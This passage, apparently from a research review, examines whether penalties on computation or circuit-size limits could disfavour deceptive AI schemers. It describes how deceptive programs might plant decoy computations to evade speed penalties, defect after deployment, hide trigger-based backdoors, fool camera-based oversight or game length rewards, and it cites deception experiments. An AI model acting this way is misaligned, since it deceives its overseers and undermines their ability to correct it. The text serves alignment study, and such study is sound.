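Since the search takes up most of the computation, another option is to penalize it less. Lucassen imagined giving a model a testing service. The model would submit a candidate program, and the service would run it on a large training set and return only its average score. Developers would add little to the penalty for these tests, so the chosen program's final run would account for more of the total.

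In the earlier example, the discount removes the million steps for running each candidate and the 1,000 for scoring it. Generating the candidates still takes 10,000 × 1,000 steps, or 10 million, against one million for the final run. The final run is now one eleventh of the total instead of one part in 10,000, but the search still takes most of the steps. The discount also removes a useful pressure, because slow candidates no longer make the search slower in a way that the penalty counts. The penalty therefore stops favouring sets of candidates that are fast on average and favours candidates that are quick to generate, which comes close to favouring simple ones.

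Another difficulty is that a model could disguise its other calculations as candidates to get the discount. Outside artificial examples, developers also don't know which subtasks the model will learn, so they can't prepare a suitable training set for each one.

Lucassen's most direct proposal was a model with two outputs, the first of which is a single bit. If the bit is 0, the second output is the answer to the problem. If it is 1, the second output is a learning program, which then receives the problem and produces the same two kinds of output. The chain ends when some program gives an answer. That last program's running time determines the penalty for every program before it, so outputting an explicit learning program reduces the penalized steps from n(m + f + l) + f* to f* alone.

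It is difficult to choose what to show the model before it writes the learning program. If developers show it the actual problem, it can spend any amount of time solving it and then output a program that just prints the answer. That final program takes almost no time to run, so the penalty doesn't count the time spent finding the answer. If they show it something unrelated, it has no basis for designing a search that suits the problem. The right input would be partly informative, but Lucassen did not find a way to choose one.

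Even with a suitable input, the earlier programs could use unlimited computation, since only the last one counts. Developers could add a mild penalty on the earlier programs, but those programs might then consider only a few candidates, none of them fast. Lucassen saw some promise in this version of the problem because the earlier programs would only have to avoid excluding fast candidates, not prefer them. The developers could then apply the preference for speed directly to the last program.

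### Measuring the last program

Another of Hubinger's mentees wrote the 2022 review that treated his argument as close to settled. The review also sets out a more formal description of programs that learn. With inputs and outputs coded as whole numbers, an ordinary program has the type N → N, meaning that it takes a number and returns a number. A program's type τ can take one of two forms:

τ = N → N, or τ = N → (N → τ) → N.

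In the second form, the program takes an input and a numbered list of other programs, and returns an output. If the list contains only ordinary programs, the program that takes it is a type-1 meta-learner. A type-2 meta-learner can have type-1 meta-learners on its list, and so on. The same learner might answer an easy question directly but search through several levels of nesting for a harder one, so averaging its running time over inputs mixes very different kinds of computation.

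These lists can be infinite, so a learner that runs an inner search to the end might never return to its own list. According to the review, fast learners will therefore probably give each inner search a limited computation budget. If the outer learner can cut off any inner search and move on to the next, a fixed point looks unlikely, because it would require every inner search that might produce the answer to find the fastest program before any other acceptable one.

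The review instead proposes to penalize only the program that produces the final answer. Suppose a model runs for 100 million steps, and the program that produces the answer starts after 99 million. If developers had a copy of the model that stopped just before that program started, they could subtract the copy's running time from the full model's and penalize the remaining million steps. If a model doesn't search at all, the difference is its whole running time, so the method becomes an ordinary speed penalty.

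To get such a copy, developers would retrain the model on the same problem to still score well but give a different answer, while running for as long as possible without exceeding the original's time. The first copy might stop just one step early, so developers would cut 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on until they passed the point where the last program began, and then narrow down where that point was. For a last program of a million steps, this takes about 21 rounds of retraining, repeated for every problem and every step of the main training. The author offered this method only as evidence that a solution might exist in principle.

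The method could fail even with unlimited computing power. Retraining might change the order of the search, and the copy's running time would then be no guide to the original's. If the model remembers its best answer so far, the copy may return an answer from much earlier, so the difference between the two running times would include more than the last program. If the model alternates between several candidates, as a dovetailing search does, no single moment separates the last program from the rest. The author expected such searches to be too slow to matter here.

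A deceptive program could also exploit the method, which makes it least reliable in the case it was designed for. The program might do its scheming and most of its work in 999,000 steps, then use 1,000 more to run what looks like a separate program that outputs the answer. The developers would find the boundary between the two parts and penalize only the last 1,000 steps. The author considered varying the cuts at random to expose such decoys, but did not want to rely on outwitting a program that may already be deceptive.

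### Training on partly solved mazes

The review also describes a failed attempt to pass on the preference for speed through the choice of training problems. Its example is a maze with fire doors that lead to exits through long tunnels. Taking a tunnel always requires more steps than solving the maze, but the instructions are simpler because they only involve walking straight ahead. A model with the intended goal avoids the fire doors because it understands what they are for. A model that has learned to avoid red doors marked "exit" may go through a yellow fire door. A deceptive model solves every maze properly in training and takes the fire doors after deployment.

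The author acknowledged that the example treats steps in the maze as if they were steps of computation. But walking down a long tunnel may take very little computation, while finding a short route may take a lot. A penalty on computation could therefore favour the fire doors that the example is meant to discourage.

The proposal was to give the model a complete maze with probability p, and otherwise a maze with the first part of the route already drawn in. Quick rules should be able to finish a route without any search. The author hoped that the model would then combine these rules to solve complete mazes, instead of searching for a program to solve them.

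Nothing guarantees that it would. The fastest way to solve a whole problem often isn't a combination of the fastest ways to solve its parts, so the model might use the quick rules for partial mazes and a full search for complete ones. Some problems, such as a single yes-or-no question, have no obvious partial solution. The author thought the biggest difficulty would be unfamiliar problems, for which the model has no quick rules and might go back to searching.

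The author also conjectured that no preference for speed is passed on to an inner search under every kind of training, so developers would need a different method for each combination of training problems and score. Finding the right method might be as hard as understanding the training process well enough to rule out its worst outcomes directly, in which case the speed penalty would save them little work.

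## Does a realistic mix of speed and simplicity disfavour deception?

A preference for speed might still disfavour a schemer that training selects directly, even if it doesn't affect what an inner search finds. Developers can't rely on speed alone, because the fastest program for a set of training examples is often one that has memorized them. They would also have to reward short descriptions, which people already suspected of favouring schemers. Whether such a mixture disfavours deception depends on how much computation scheming takes, how much it shortens the description, and how the mixture weights speed against simplicity.

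### Why speed needs simplicity

A strong enough penalty on running time or circuit depth selects a lookup table, as Hubinger points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. The table is right about every training example but useless for any other input. Loops can cause a milder version of the problem. If no training example needs more than 20 rounds of a loop, a program with the loop's instructions written out 20 times can skip the steps that manage the loop. It runs slightly faster but fails on any input that needs more than 20 rounds.

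Hubinger's main example is a simulation of perfect spheres bouncing around in a box. During training, most spheres collide only with their near neighbours. The simplest program applies one collision rule to every pair of spheres. With 1,000 spheres, it checks 499,500 pairs at every moment. If each sphere has six neighbours, a program that checks only neighbouring pairs checks 3,000, so a preference for speed strongly favours it. But the faster program's predictions become wrong once the spheres start to mix.

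More varied training data would help here, since a program trained on it has to learn the general rule. Paul Colognese, who wrote *Deception I ain't got time for that* under Hubinger's mentorship, suggested also testing candidates on new kinds of input and rejecting those that fail. A commenter doubted that this addresses the main problem. If most of the fast programs are close to lookup tables, most of those that pass the test will be lookup tables with a few more entries.

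The usual remedy is to penalize length as well as computation. For a program p, let L(p) be the length of its description in bits and T(p) the computation it uses. Its total cost is then

C(p) = L(p) + λT(p),

where the weight λ is the number of bits that one step is worth. Among programs that perform equally well, training favours the one with the lowest cost. A weight of zero gives a pure simplicity prior, and a very large weight brings back the lookup table.

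Neural networks seem to have the length term built in. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) measured how often a network with random parameters computes each possible function, and found a bias towards simple ones. Drawing the parameters from a wider range weakened this bias, and the networks with the weaker bias generalized significantly worse when the function to be learned was simple. No network did well when the function was very complex. Developers who penalize computation are therefore adding a speed term to an existing preference for simplicity, and they have reason not to weaken that preference.

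Suppose an honest program H and a deceptive program D perform equally well in training. The mixture favours the honest one if

λ(T(D) − T(H)) > L(H) − L(D).

For example, if honesty takes 2,000 more bits and deception takes 50,000 more steps, the weight has to be above 0.04 bits per step for honesty to win. The result also depends on whether the penalty applies to the number of steps or, as in the variant that Filan and colleagues proposed, to its logarithm. Under a logarithmic penalty, a deceptive program that runs 10% longer than an honest one is penalised by only 0.14 bits more, however long both programs run, so it would win if it were a single bit shorter.

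### Storing a goal or working it out

In April 2022 Yonadav Shavit, who had discussed the question at length with Hubinger, argued that a suitable mix of speed and simplicity favours honesty. His post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, compares three kinds of mesa-optimizer. All three contain the same planner and encode the fact that a world exists outside training.

| Type of model | What it has to store besides the shared parts | Extra work on every task |
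|---|---|---|
| Honest | A way to find a good proxy for the training objective | None |
| Simple deceptive | A very simple goal of its own | Working out that it should do well in training, and what training rewards |
| Fast deceptive | The proxy, its own goal and a test for whether it is still in training | Running the test |

"Honest" means only that the model directly pursues something that matches the training objective during training. It may still go wrong elsewhere.

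The fast deceptive model is both slower and more complex than the honest one, because it contains everything the honest model contains plus a second goal and a test. No positive weighting of speed and simplicity therefore favours it. The simple deceptive model is a stronger competitor. It stores less than the honest model, but on every task it has to work out again why it should perform well and what performing well involves. Which model is favoured depends on whether the mix penalises storing this information more than recomputing it each time.

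Shavit guessed that storing a fact is usually more efficient than finding it by search, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates. He pointed to chess programs, whose developers keep finding better rules of thumb. A program without a few years of these improvements needs exponentially more computation to compensate. He called the intuition vague and asked others to estimate the exchange rate between storage and computation. He thought researchers could measure it on models close to those of 2022.

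His training recipe starts by letting a network make only a few passes over each problem, feeding its output back in as input. If the network can't learn the task well, developers allow slightly more passes and continue training. The simple deceptive model needs time for its extra reasoning, so the honest model should reach good performance first. Developers with a fixed budget already have a reason to do something like this, since doubling the passes per task halves the number of tasks they can train on.

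In the comments, one reader objected that most of what a competent model does is work out what people want, so a schemer would need little extra computation to do the same. Shavit answered with the example of a customer-service chatbot. A model whose goal is to do whatever people seem to want infers from the conversation that they want politeness, and is polite. A model whose goal is to make paperclips first has to work out that it can't make many now, and that pleasing its overseers will let it make more later. It then has to do everything the first model did, so it needs extra steps however little computation it takes to infer people's wishes. The reader came round to the view that the schemer is either slower or more complex.

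Another objection was that the comparison treats the planner as a separate part that can be given any goal. Nobody knows whether gradient descent produces such a part. Shavit replied that his case is stronger if a model's goals are spread across many habits, since a second set of goals would then take up much more space. But he conceded that his argument doesn't cover a model that guards diamonds, learns that its overseers judge it by camera footage, and fools the cameras when it gets the chance. That model has no secret further goal, so it has no overhead to penalize.

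Shavit also limited his claim to schemers that training favours because they need few resources. A model might instead pick up a bad goal early, realise that training would change it, and then protect it. A preference among finished programs may come too late to prevent this, although it would keep some pressure on such a model.

### What memory and tuning do to the argument

*Musings on the Speed Prior*, which Hubinger had published a month earlier, presents arguments for and against favouring speed as a dialogue. He accepts that a deceptive model needs one more planning step than a model that simply plans to do the task, but doubts that skipping this step saves enough computation to matter. Once the mixture includes description length, an honest model has to save enough computation to outweigh any extra bits in its description, and nobody has a good estimate of either quantity.

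He adds that memory can shrink the saving. Once a schemer has worked out what training rewards, it can store the conclusion and look it up later, so the time penalty then applies only to the lookup.

How much this helps the schemer depends on where the conclusion is stored. If it is stored in the program's description, that description must include the same information that makes the honest model longer, plus the schemer's own goal. The schemer then resembles Shavit's fast deceptive model, which does worse than the honest model on both speed and simplicity. But if the model has a memory that lasts from one task to the next and doesn't count towards its description, it can do the reasoning once and spread that computation over every later task. Shavit agreed that there may be no effective speed prior in this case, and recommended avoiding such memory.

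Developers also have to find the right weighting of speed and simplicity, because an argument that some mixture favours honesty is of little use if they don't know which one. Circuit size needs no separate term for length, so there is no weighting to tune. Hubinger knew of no reason why the balance it strikes should be the right one, and no strong reason why it should be wrong.

His evidence that favouring speed would hurt performance comes from double descent, a pattern in how a network's error on new data changes with its size. As the network gets bigger, this error first falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where the network can only just fit its training data, then falls again. If size stands for computation, choosing the least computation that fits the data means choosing a network at the peak.

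Hubinger replied that developers could penalize depth instead. Networks perform about equally well across a wide range of width-to-depth ratios, so a shallow network need not be worse. A commenter argued that double descent provides little evidence about speed anyway, because the experiments vary width, and networks of equal depth take about the same time to run.

As Hubinger notes, though, falling back on depth means giving up circuit size and average running time, which leaves only circuit depth and maximum running time. Depth is the measure that penalises lookup tables least, and a limit on maximum running time leaves spare computation for scheming on every easy task. The versions that look safest for performance are therefore weaker against deception.

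Hubinger came to doubt that a speed prior could solve safety problems on its own. He still thought that giving speed more weight would probably make models safer, if developers could accept any resulting loss in performance.

### Average computation, early answers and constant gates

Colognese preferred a penalty on average computation to a cap on the maximum, because the penalty also applies to scheming on easy tasks. His argument depends on defining misbehaviour as any computation that doesn't contribute to good performance. But the reasoning that leads a schemer to perform well arguably does contribute to its performance. In that case, the penalty helps only if training can also find a program that performs as well without that reasoning.

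Shavit's recipe limits the maximum computation per task, since every task gets the same number of passes. Colognese proposed penalising the average instead, by training a second model to predict how many passes each task needs. He also proposed attaching outputs to many of a network's layers and rewarding the network for answering from an early one. A model that is already deceptive could exploit this by leaving one key detail until the end, so that its early answers are poor and it gets more computation. He expected checks for deception to make a speed penalty more effective, because a deceptive model would have to use extra computation to avoid them.

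Training trace priors, which the alignment researcher Adam Jermyn has explored, penalize parts of a circuit that are never exercised in training. The simplest version records each gate's output on the training examples and penalizes the gate if the output never changes, because a decision to defect may appear as a gate whose output is 0 throughout training and 1 after deployment. A smallest circuit can't contain such a gate, but a trace prior could also penalize one in a circuit that is far from minimal.

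A trace prior removes some calculations that a depth penalty leaves in place. A circuit of depth 10 can contain a calculation of depth 9 that always gives the same result in training, and removing it would not make the circuit shallower. A trace prior replaces the result with a constant. It also does not penalise deep circuits, so it does not favour storing the results of long calculations in tables. In the example of the spheres, however, it has the same fault as a speed prior, because it removes the rules for pairs that never collided in training.

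A circuit can also compute whether to defect without any gate that stays constant in training. Let y be the correct output, and let A and B be two signals that are never both 1 in training. The circuit should output y unless A and B are both 1, in which case it should output 1. The obvious design is y OR (A AND B), but its AND gate is 0 throughout training. The equivalent circuit (y OR A) AND (y OR B) uses one more gate and avoids the penalty, because all three of its gates can vary from one training example to the next.

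### The direct translator and the human imitator

The same weighing of bits against steps comes up in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI system to report information it has when nobody can check its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem using two networks. The predictor forecasts what a camera will show in a room that contains a diamond. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers train the reporter on cases where people know the answer.

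Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and reports what it represents. A human imitator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ if a robber takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a convincing fake.

A penalty on description length can wrongly favour the imitator over the translator. The imitator's length depends on how complicated human beliefs are, which is fixed, while the translator may have to get longer as the predictor represents the world less like we do. A penalty on computation may help less than it first appears to. The imitator has to reason through a whole human model of the world to answer a single question that the translator can look up, but the lookup also takes more computation as the predictor grows.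 If the predictor has 10 trillion variables, answering almost any question might require consulting a great many of them.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu saw some hope because the predictor has already done most of the reasoning and the translator can reuse it. If the training questions are too hard for the imitator ever to reason through perfectly, more computation will always make it more accurate, and the translator might have a lasting advantage. This argument fails if the questions are easy enough for the imitator to answer them all correctly with a fixed amount of computation. Very hard questions don't necessarily help either, since neither reporter could decipher an encrypted message. The training set would need questions that are hard for the imitator but not for the translator, and switching to translation would have to save more time than any other change to the imitator.

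One of their other proposals shows how a speed penalty can favour a dishonest answer. It penalises the reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it waits for. This should favour the translator, since the diamond's fate is settled before the predictor computes what the camera will show. But suppose a robber first tampers with the camera and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the tampering is done, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be is still uncertain, so a reporter that only has to match human belief can answer sooner.

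Hubinger thought the hope too fragile, for the same reason as with deception. The time penalty has to be combined with a length penalty, and in the worst case the translator is so much longer that no saving in time makes up for it, a possibility the report had left open. The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* lists the main counterexamples, some of which again suppose that imitation is much simpler and faster than translation. For example, one group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, but an imitator can easily meet this condition by using that state as a source of random numbers. Friedl et al. (2026) have since defined the problem formally using causal diagrams.

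### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to quantify the comparison in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training would produce schemers. He distinguishes the reasoning that leads a model to do well in training from the reasoning it needs to check whether it is time to act. The checking could take more computation, especially if developers set traps and the model must avoid every one. Sabotaging its work before it escapes control, and hiding the sabotage, would take still more, but a schemer can choose not to do this.

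His estimate covers only the decision to do well. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If the decision takes at least 10 steps, and the model doesn't start on the task until it has decided, scheming uses about 0.1% of the computation. He also assumed that representing a goal such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, so a schemer with a simpler goal saves no more than 0.0001% of them. In percentage terms, the extra computation is about a thousand times the saving in parameters.

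These are percentages of different things, however, so the comparison depends on how strongly training favours speed and simplicity. Carlsmith called the calculation initial and hazy, and noted that it might not apply to models that reason about scheming in parallel with the task, or that remember the decision from one input to the next. The figure for parameters is also open to dispute, because it assumes that a capable model already represents the intended goal and only has to point to it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues instead that human values may involve so many rules and exceptions that training settles on a simpler and possibly dangerous pattern in the data.

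Carlsmith's best guess was that the disadvantage of scheming's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal. He didn't consider this a strong argument, because a difference of 0.1% could easily matter less than other factors, such as how early developers stop training. A speed penalty only works if training is sensitive enough to the overhead of the extra reasoning. Developers could raise that overhead with tighter time limits or better traps, but he warned that some of these measures come close to using less capable models.

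### Experiments with length penalties

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research, published *TAIS RFP*, a guide to the technical work it wanted to support. *TAIS RFP* suggests starting from ideas like the speed prior and checking whether they have counterparts in more realistic descriptions of how networks train. It says people had discussed the likelihood of scheming "without strong theoretical underpinnings". The broader topic, theoretical work on inductive biases, was not one of the funder's favourites, nor one of those it marked for a particularly high bar.

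As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have penalized computation and measured whether this makes a model with a hidden goal less likely to survive training. Researchers could run one with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Developers can count the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that reasoning and penalize length directly.

Without such a penalty, there may be no pressure for speed. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning normally gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model used 50 tokens or 2,000. Twenty tokens of scheming would then not lower the reward. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* concluded that speed isn't really a prior, since slowness can count against a way of thinking only if it lowers the reward. Carlsmith left open the possibility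 that gradient descent might favour speed even when it doesn't raise the reward.

Length penalties also don't reliably select the least computation needed for the task. In one run in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025), a model's output became drastically shorter while its reward kept rising, which the paper treats as gaming the reward. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found a different failure in a 4-billion-parameter model. A reward for short reasoning at first made the model more concise without making it less accurate, but its reasoning later grew longer again, mostly in wrong answers. Neither run closely resembles what the argument for a speed prior assumes, which is that training compares programs that perform equally well and selects the fastest.

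The closest thing to a safety test is in *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, which gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer and checked whether their written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Models trained with a length penalty acknowledged it more faithfully. This is mildly encouraging, because the penalty could have led models to leave out such admissions. But a model can use a hint without mentioning it even if it has no goal of its own to protect. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training that combines a length penalty with a reward for safety, but the reward comes from a classifier that detects harmful content and does not measure deception.

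Other experiments change how long a trained model thinks. They can't show which model a penalty would select, but they test the idea that a model has less opportunity to deceive when it thinks less. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's analysis when correcting the manager would mean losing a raise. The models preferred the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once. They became more honest when told to deliberate first, for anything from one sentence to 64, and longer deliberation generally increased their honesty further.

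The reasoning behind deceptive answers in these experiments didn't show recognizable scheming either. Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from each piece of reasoning and asked another model to guess it. The guesses were about 97% accurate for honest decisions but only 53% for deceptive ones, which is close to chance. Rephrasing the question or sampling a new answer also reversed deceptive choices much more often than honest ones. The dishonesty here looks more like an unstable first reaction than a plan, so a penalty on long reasoning might well make it more common. A schemer in Shavit and Carlsmith's sense would reason from a lasting goal, and the experiments didn't show that these models had one.

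*Lies We Can See* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the model did have a reason to deceive. GPT-5-mini played the imposter in a game where it had to kill other players without being caught. When it reasoned at high effort, its win rate fell from 58% to 21% (5 of 24 games). It kept delaying its attacks until there were no witnesses, while the other players worked on their missions. Carlsmith had described the same danger for a schemer that waits too long for a perfect opportunity. The experiment tested one model in an assigned role, and measured how well it deceived, not whether it would choose to.

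A direct test would start with a model that already schemes. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* proposes one where the model begins each answer with a short passage of scheming and then gets about as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. The post gives a 75% chance that the scheming would survive, even with a mild penalty on length. This kind of training samples several answers to the same question and makes those with higher rewards more likely. If every answer opens with the same scheming passage, none is shorter for leaving it out, so the length penalty can't favour dropping it.

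## Could a size limit separate benign circuits from deceptive ones?

A penalty on computation can make a deceptive model less likely, but a strict limit might rule one out. Developers could express a trained model as a circuit, count its gates and accept it only if it has at most s of them. This works if every deceptive solution to the task has more than s gates and at least one benign solution has s or fewer.

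Let s_B be the size of the smallest benign solution and s_D the size of the smallest deceptive one. A limit works exactly when

s_B ≤ s < s_D.

The gap, s_D − s_B, is also the number of limits that work. If it is zero or negative, no limit works. If "benign" means only "not deceptive", Christiano's conjecture amounts to the claim that the gap is always at least one gate. A usable test needs a larger gap, because developers have to choose an s inside it without knowing exactly where it starts or ends.

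A stricter meaning of "benign" can make the gap negative. In the invented gate counts used for the removal argument, the schemer had 1,000,000 gates and a circuit with the right goal needed 1,050,000. Any size limit that allows the circuit with the right goal therefore also allows the schemer.

### How small the gap can be

Suppose we add a trigger to the smallest benign circuit for a task with at least 256 input bits. The trigger is a fixed 256-bit string that makes the circuit give a wrong answer. To recognize the string, the circuit has to check all 256 bits and combine the results into one signal, which takes 255 gates because each two-input gate merges two signals into one. (The string's 0s need no extra gates if any two-input gate counts as one gate, because a gate can have the negation built in.) One XOR gate then flips an output bit whenever the trigger appears. If the benign circuit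 has s_B gates, the new one has s_B + 256, so a limit that excludes it can be at most 255 gates above the minimum.

The total hardly depends on which gates are allowed. If only AND and OR gates count toward it, the XOR gate must be built from at least three of them, which brings the total to 258. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, by Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, uses this exact minimum of three in its proofs. If the circuit only has to output 1 when it sees the trigger, a single OR gate can replace the XOR gate, and the total is 256 again.

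256 gates is a tiny fraction of a large network. At a hundred gates per parameter, a network with a trillion parameters would have 10^14 gates, so developers would have to set the limit to within about one part in 400 billion. The benign model would also have to be almost as small as possible. If a clever simplification could remove 300 of its gates, it would be larger than the smallest circuit with the trigger, so any limit that allowed it would also allow that circuit.

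Shorter triggers make the gap even smaller. A k-bit trigger needs k gates in total. If inputs are random, the chance that m training examples include the trigger is about m/2^k. With a billion examples and a 50-bit trigger, this chance is about one in a million, so 50 gates are enough for a trigger that will almost certainly not appear in training. Real inputs are not random, and some bits may never change during training. A bit that is always 0 in training can serve as the trigger by itself, with one gate.

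The example lacks most of what defines a schemer. The circuit with the trigger has no goal, and somebody had to choose the string. A schemer would have to recognize an opportunity that nobody had marked for it and then work out what to do, which could take far more than 256 gates. But a schemer that can reuse the model's existing planner may need only a few extra gates. So the example gives an upper bound on how many more gates a circuit needs to misbehave on some chosen input than to behave well, but it gives no such bound for schemers in the strict sense. Developers would presumably want to exclude both kinds of misbehaving circuit.

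### Inputs that the training data leave open

Training data fix a circuit's output on only some of its possible inputs, and a smallest circuit may do anything on the rest. Suppose a circuit controls a door. One input bit is 1 if the visitor has a valid badge, and another is 1 during a lockdown. The door should open for people with badges, except in a lockdown, but no lockdown ever happens in training. Three circuits fit the training data perfectly:

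- A wire from the badge bit to the output, which has no gates and ignores lockdowns.
- "Badge AND NOT lockdown", which has one gate (with the negation built in) and does what the developers want.
- "Badge OR lockdown", which also has one gate and opens the door to everybody during a lockdown.

A limit of zero gates excludes the circuit that the developers want, and a limit of one gate also allows its opposite. None of these circuits is scheming. The size limit fails because the data contain no information about lockdowns, so the right and wrong responses to a lockdown can require the same number of gates.

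A commenter on Christiano's post made a similar point about predicting the weather. For any number of past days, some circuits store a compressed record of those days and, like any lookup table, are useless for all others. A circuit that simulates the weather is the smallest only when there are so many days that the record needs more gates than the simulation, and the commenter didn't know how many days that would be.

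More data helps, and a standard counting argument from learning theory shows how much. By Frandsen and Miltersen's count, any circuit with 256 inputs and up to 1,000 gates can be described in about 17,300 bits, so there are at most 2^17,300 such circuits. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has a chance of less than 0.99^m of fitting m random examples. With 1.2 million examples, that chance is so small that, even among 2^17,300 circuits, almost certainly none with such an error rate fits them all. Any circuit within the limit that fits the data is then right at least 99% of the time on new inputs from the same source. A lower size limit gives the same guarantee with less data.

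This is a benefit of a size limit, but it has little bearing on deception. The 256-bit trigger makes a circuit wrong on one input in 2^256, which is far less than 1%. The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the training data, whereas a deceptive model misbehaves when conditions differ from training. Developers can fix particular failures by adding examples of lockdowns to the training data, but they cannot add examples of situations they don't foresee or can't reproduce.

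### Rice's theorem and finite circuits

Developers would need to know the minimum to set a limit within a few hundred gates of it. Another commenter on Christiano's post thought that finding the minimum was impossible in general and cited Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no program can correctly determine for every program whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. This is because a program may run forever, and no general method can tell whether it will.

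Circuits don't have this problem because they have no loops and a fixed number of inputs. One can check whether a circuit is the smallest for its function by running it, and every circuit with fewer gates, on every input. This always finishes with the right answer. Even for programs, Rice's theorem wouldn't cover the question directly, because the theorem is about which function a program computes, while being the smallest depends on how the program computes it. (Finding the shortest program for a given output is also impossible in general, but that takes a separate proof.) *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) likewise finds that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether it is decidable if an arbitrary machine has some trait, such as being contained or moral.

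The method for circuits is too slow to be practical, though. Just writing down the function of a circuit with 20 inputs takes about a million runs, and with 256 inputs it takes more than 10^77. So the useful question is whether a much faster method exists.

### The Minimum Circuit Size Problem

Complexity theorists study this question as the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, or MCSP. The input is a number s and a function's truth table, which lists the output for each of the 2^n combinations of n input bits. The task is to decide whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. For example, the majority function on three bits has the truth table 00010111. With AND and OR gates, the answer is yes for s = 4 and no for s = 3.

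A "yes" answer is easy to check, because anyone who has the small circuit can run it on every row of the table. Problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check make up the class NP. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. For MCSP, the input is as long as the table, so even a polynomial-time algorithm would take time exponential in n.

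Nobody has proved that MCSP is NP-hard, despite attempts since at least the 1970s (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026, *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*). Part of the reason is that a proof of the usual kind would also show that two complexity classes, EXP and ZPP, are different, as Murray and Williams (2017) showed in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*. Most theorists believe that these classes differ, but nobody knows how to prove it. The lack of a proof that MCSP is NP-hard is therefore only weak evidence that MCSP is easy.

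The problem probably isn't NP-hard when the size limit is very small compared with the truth table. *Simple general magnification of circuit lower bounds* (2025) considers limits in this range. So few functions have circuits that small that NP-hardness would make the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of complexity classes above NP, collapse to a finite number of levels, which few theorists expect. This range matters for AI because any circuit that could exist would be tiny compared with its complete truth table. Evidence that the problem is hard in this range comes mainly from cryptography instead.

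### Variants closer to machine learning

AI models usually have many output bits. *NP-Hardness of Circuit Minimization for Multi-Output Functions* (Ilango, Loff and Oliveira, 2020) proves that finding the minimum circuit size for such functions is NP-hard, using a randomized translation from a known NP-hard problem. Its example of why outputs need to be considered together is the multiplication of two n × n matrices of bits. The best circuits share work between the n² entries of the answer, so their size grows considerably more slowly than n³, even though each entry on its own takes a number of gates at least proportional to n.

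The variant closest to training gives the algorithm a list of inputs with their correct outputs and asks whether a circuit with at most s gates matches the list, whatever it does on other inputs. Ilango and colleagues note that earlier work in learning theory already implied that this problem is NP-hard. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved NP-hardness when the algorithm receives the whole truth table, with the irrelevant rows marked. Hardness is more difficult to prove in this case because the longer input gives the algorithm more time.

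So if P and NP differ, as nearly everybody expects, no efficient method can always find the size of the smallest circuit that fits a set of training data. The title of *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size* seems to offer some hope that an efficient method could at least get close. Allender, Ilango and Vafa (2021) consider the task of telling functions that have circuits much smaller than a threshold from functions that have no circuit within that threshold. They prove that a very simple kind of translation, one that circuits of fixed depth can carry out, can't turn even the parity problem into this task.

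The main step in their proof is a majority vote. Suppose a translation in which each output bit depends on at most 10 input bits turns some string x into the table of a function that needs a large circuit. Flipping any single bit of x changes its parity, so 21 strings that each differ from x in a different single bit must all produce tables with small circuits. Each entry of the original table depends on at most 10 bits of x, so at least 11 of the 21 new tables have the same entry in that place. A circuit that takes a majority vote among the 21 small circuits therefore computes the original function. This circuit is also small, which contradicts the assumption that the function needs a large one.

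This result rules out one easy way to prove that approximation is hard, and most well-known NP-hard problems can be proved hard that way. It doesn't provide an algorithm for estimating circuit size. Allender and colleagues think MCSP is likely not in P.

Recent results suggest that approximation is hard too:

- In 2025, Hirahara and Ilango proved that approximating the minimum to within some constant factor is NP-hard, in a weaker sense that allows slower translations. They rely on three assumptions that Goldberg and colleagues describe as very strong, though plausible.
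- Goldberg and colleagues replace the truth table with a circuit that generates labelled examples, which is more like a source of training data. The task is to tell functions with a circuit of size s from functions that even enormously larger circuits can't predict noticeably better than chance. They show that this is NP-hard under two assumptions, one from cryptography and one about the length of logical proofs.
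- Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026), in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, study circuits without NOT gates. They assume that even randomized algorithms need exponential time for a standard NP-hard problem called 3SAT. No polynomial-time algorithm can then tell lists of examples that a circuit of size n fits from lists that no circuit of size n^c fits, for any fixed c. With c = 2, this is the difference between a thousand gates and a million.

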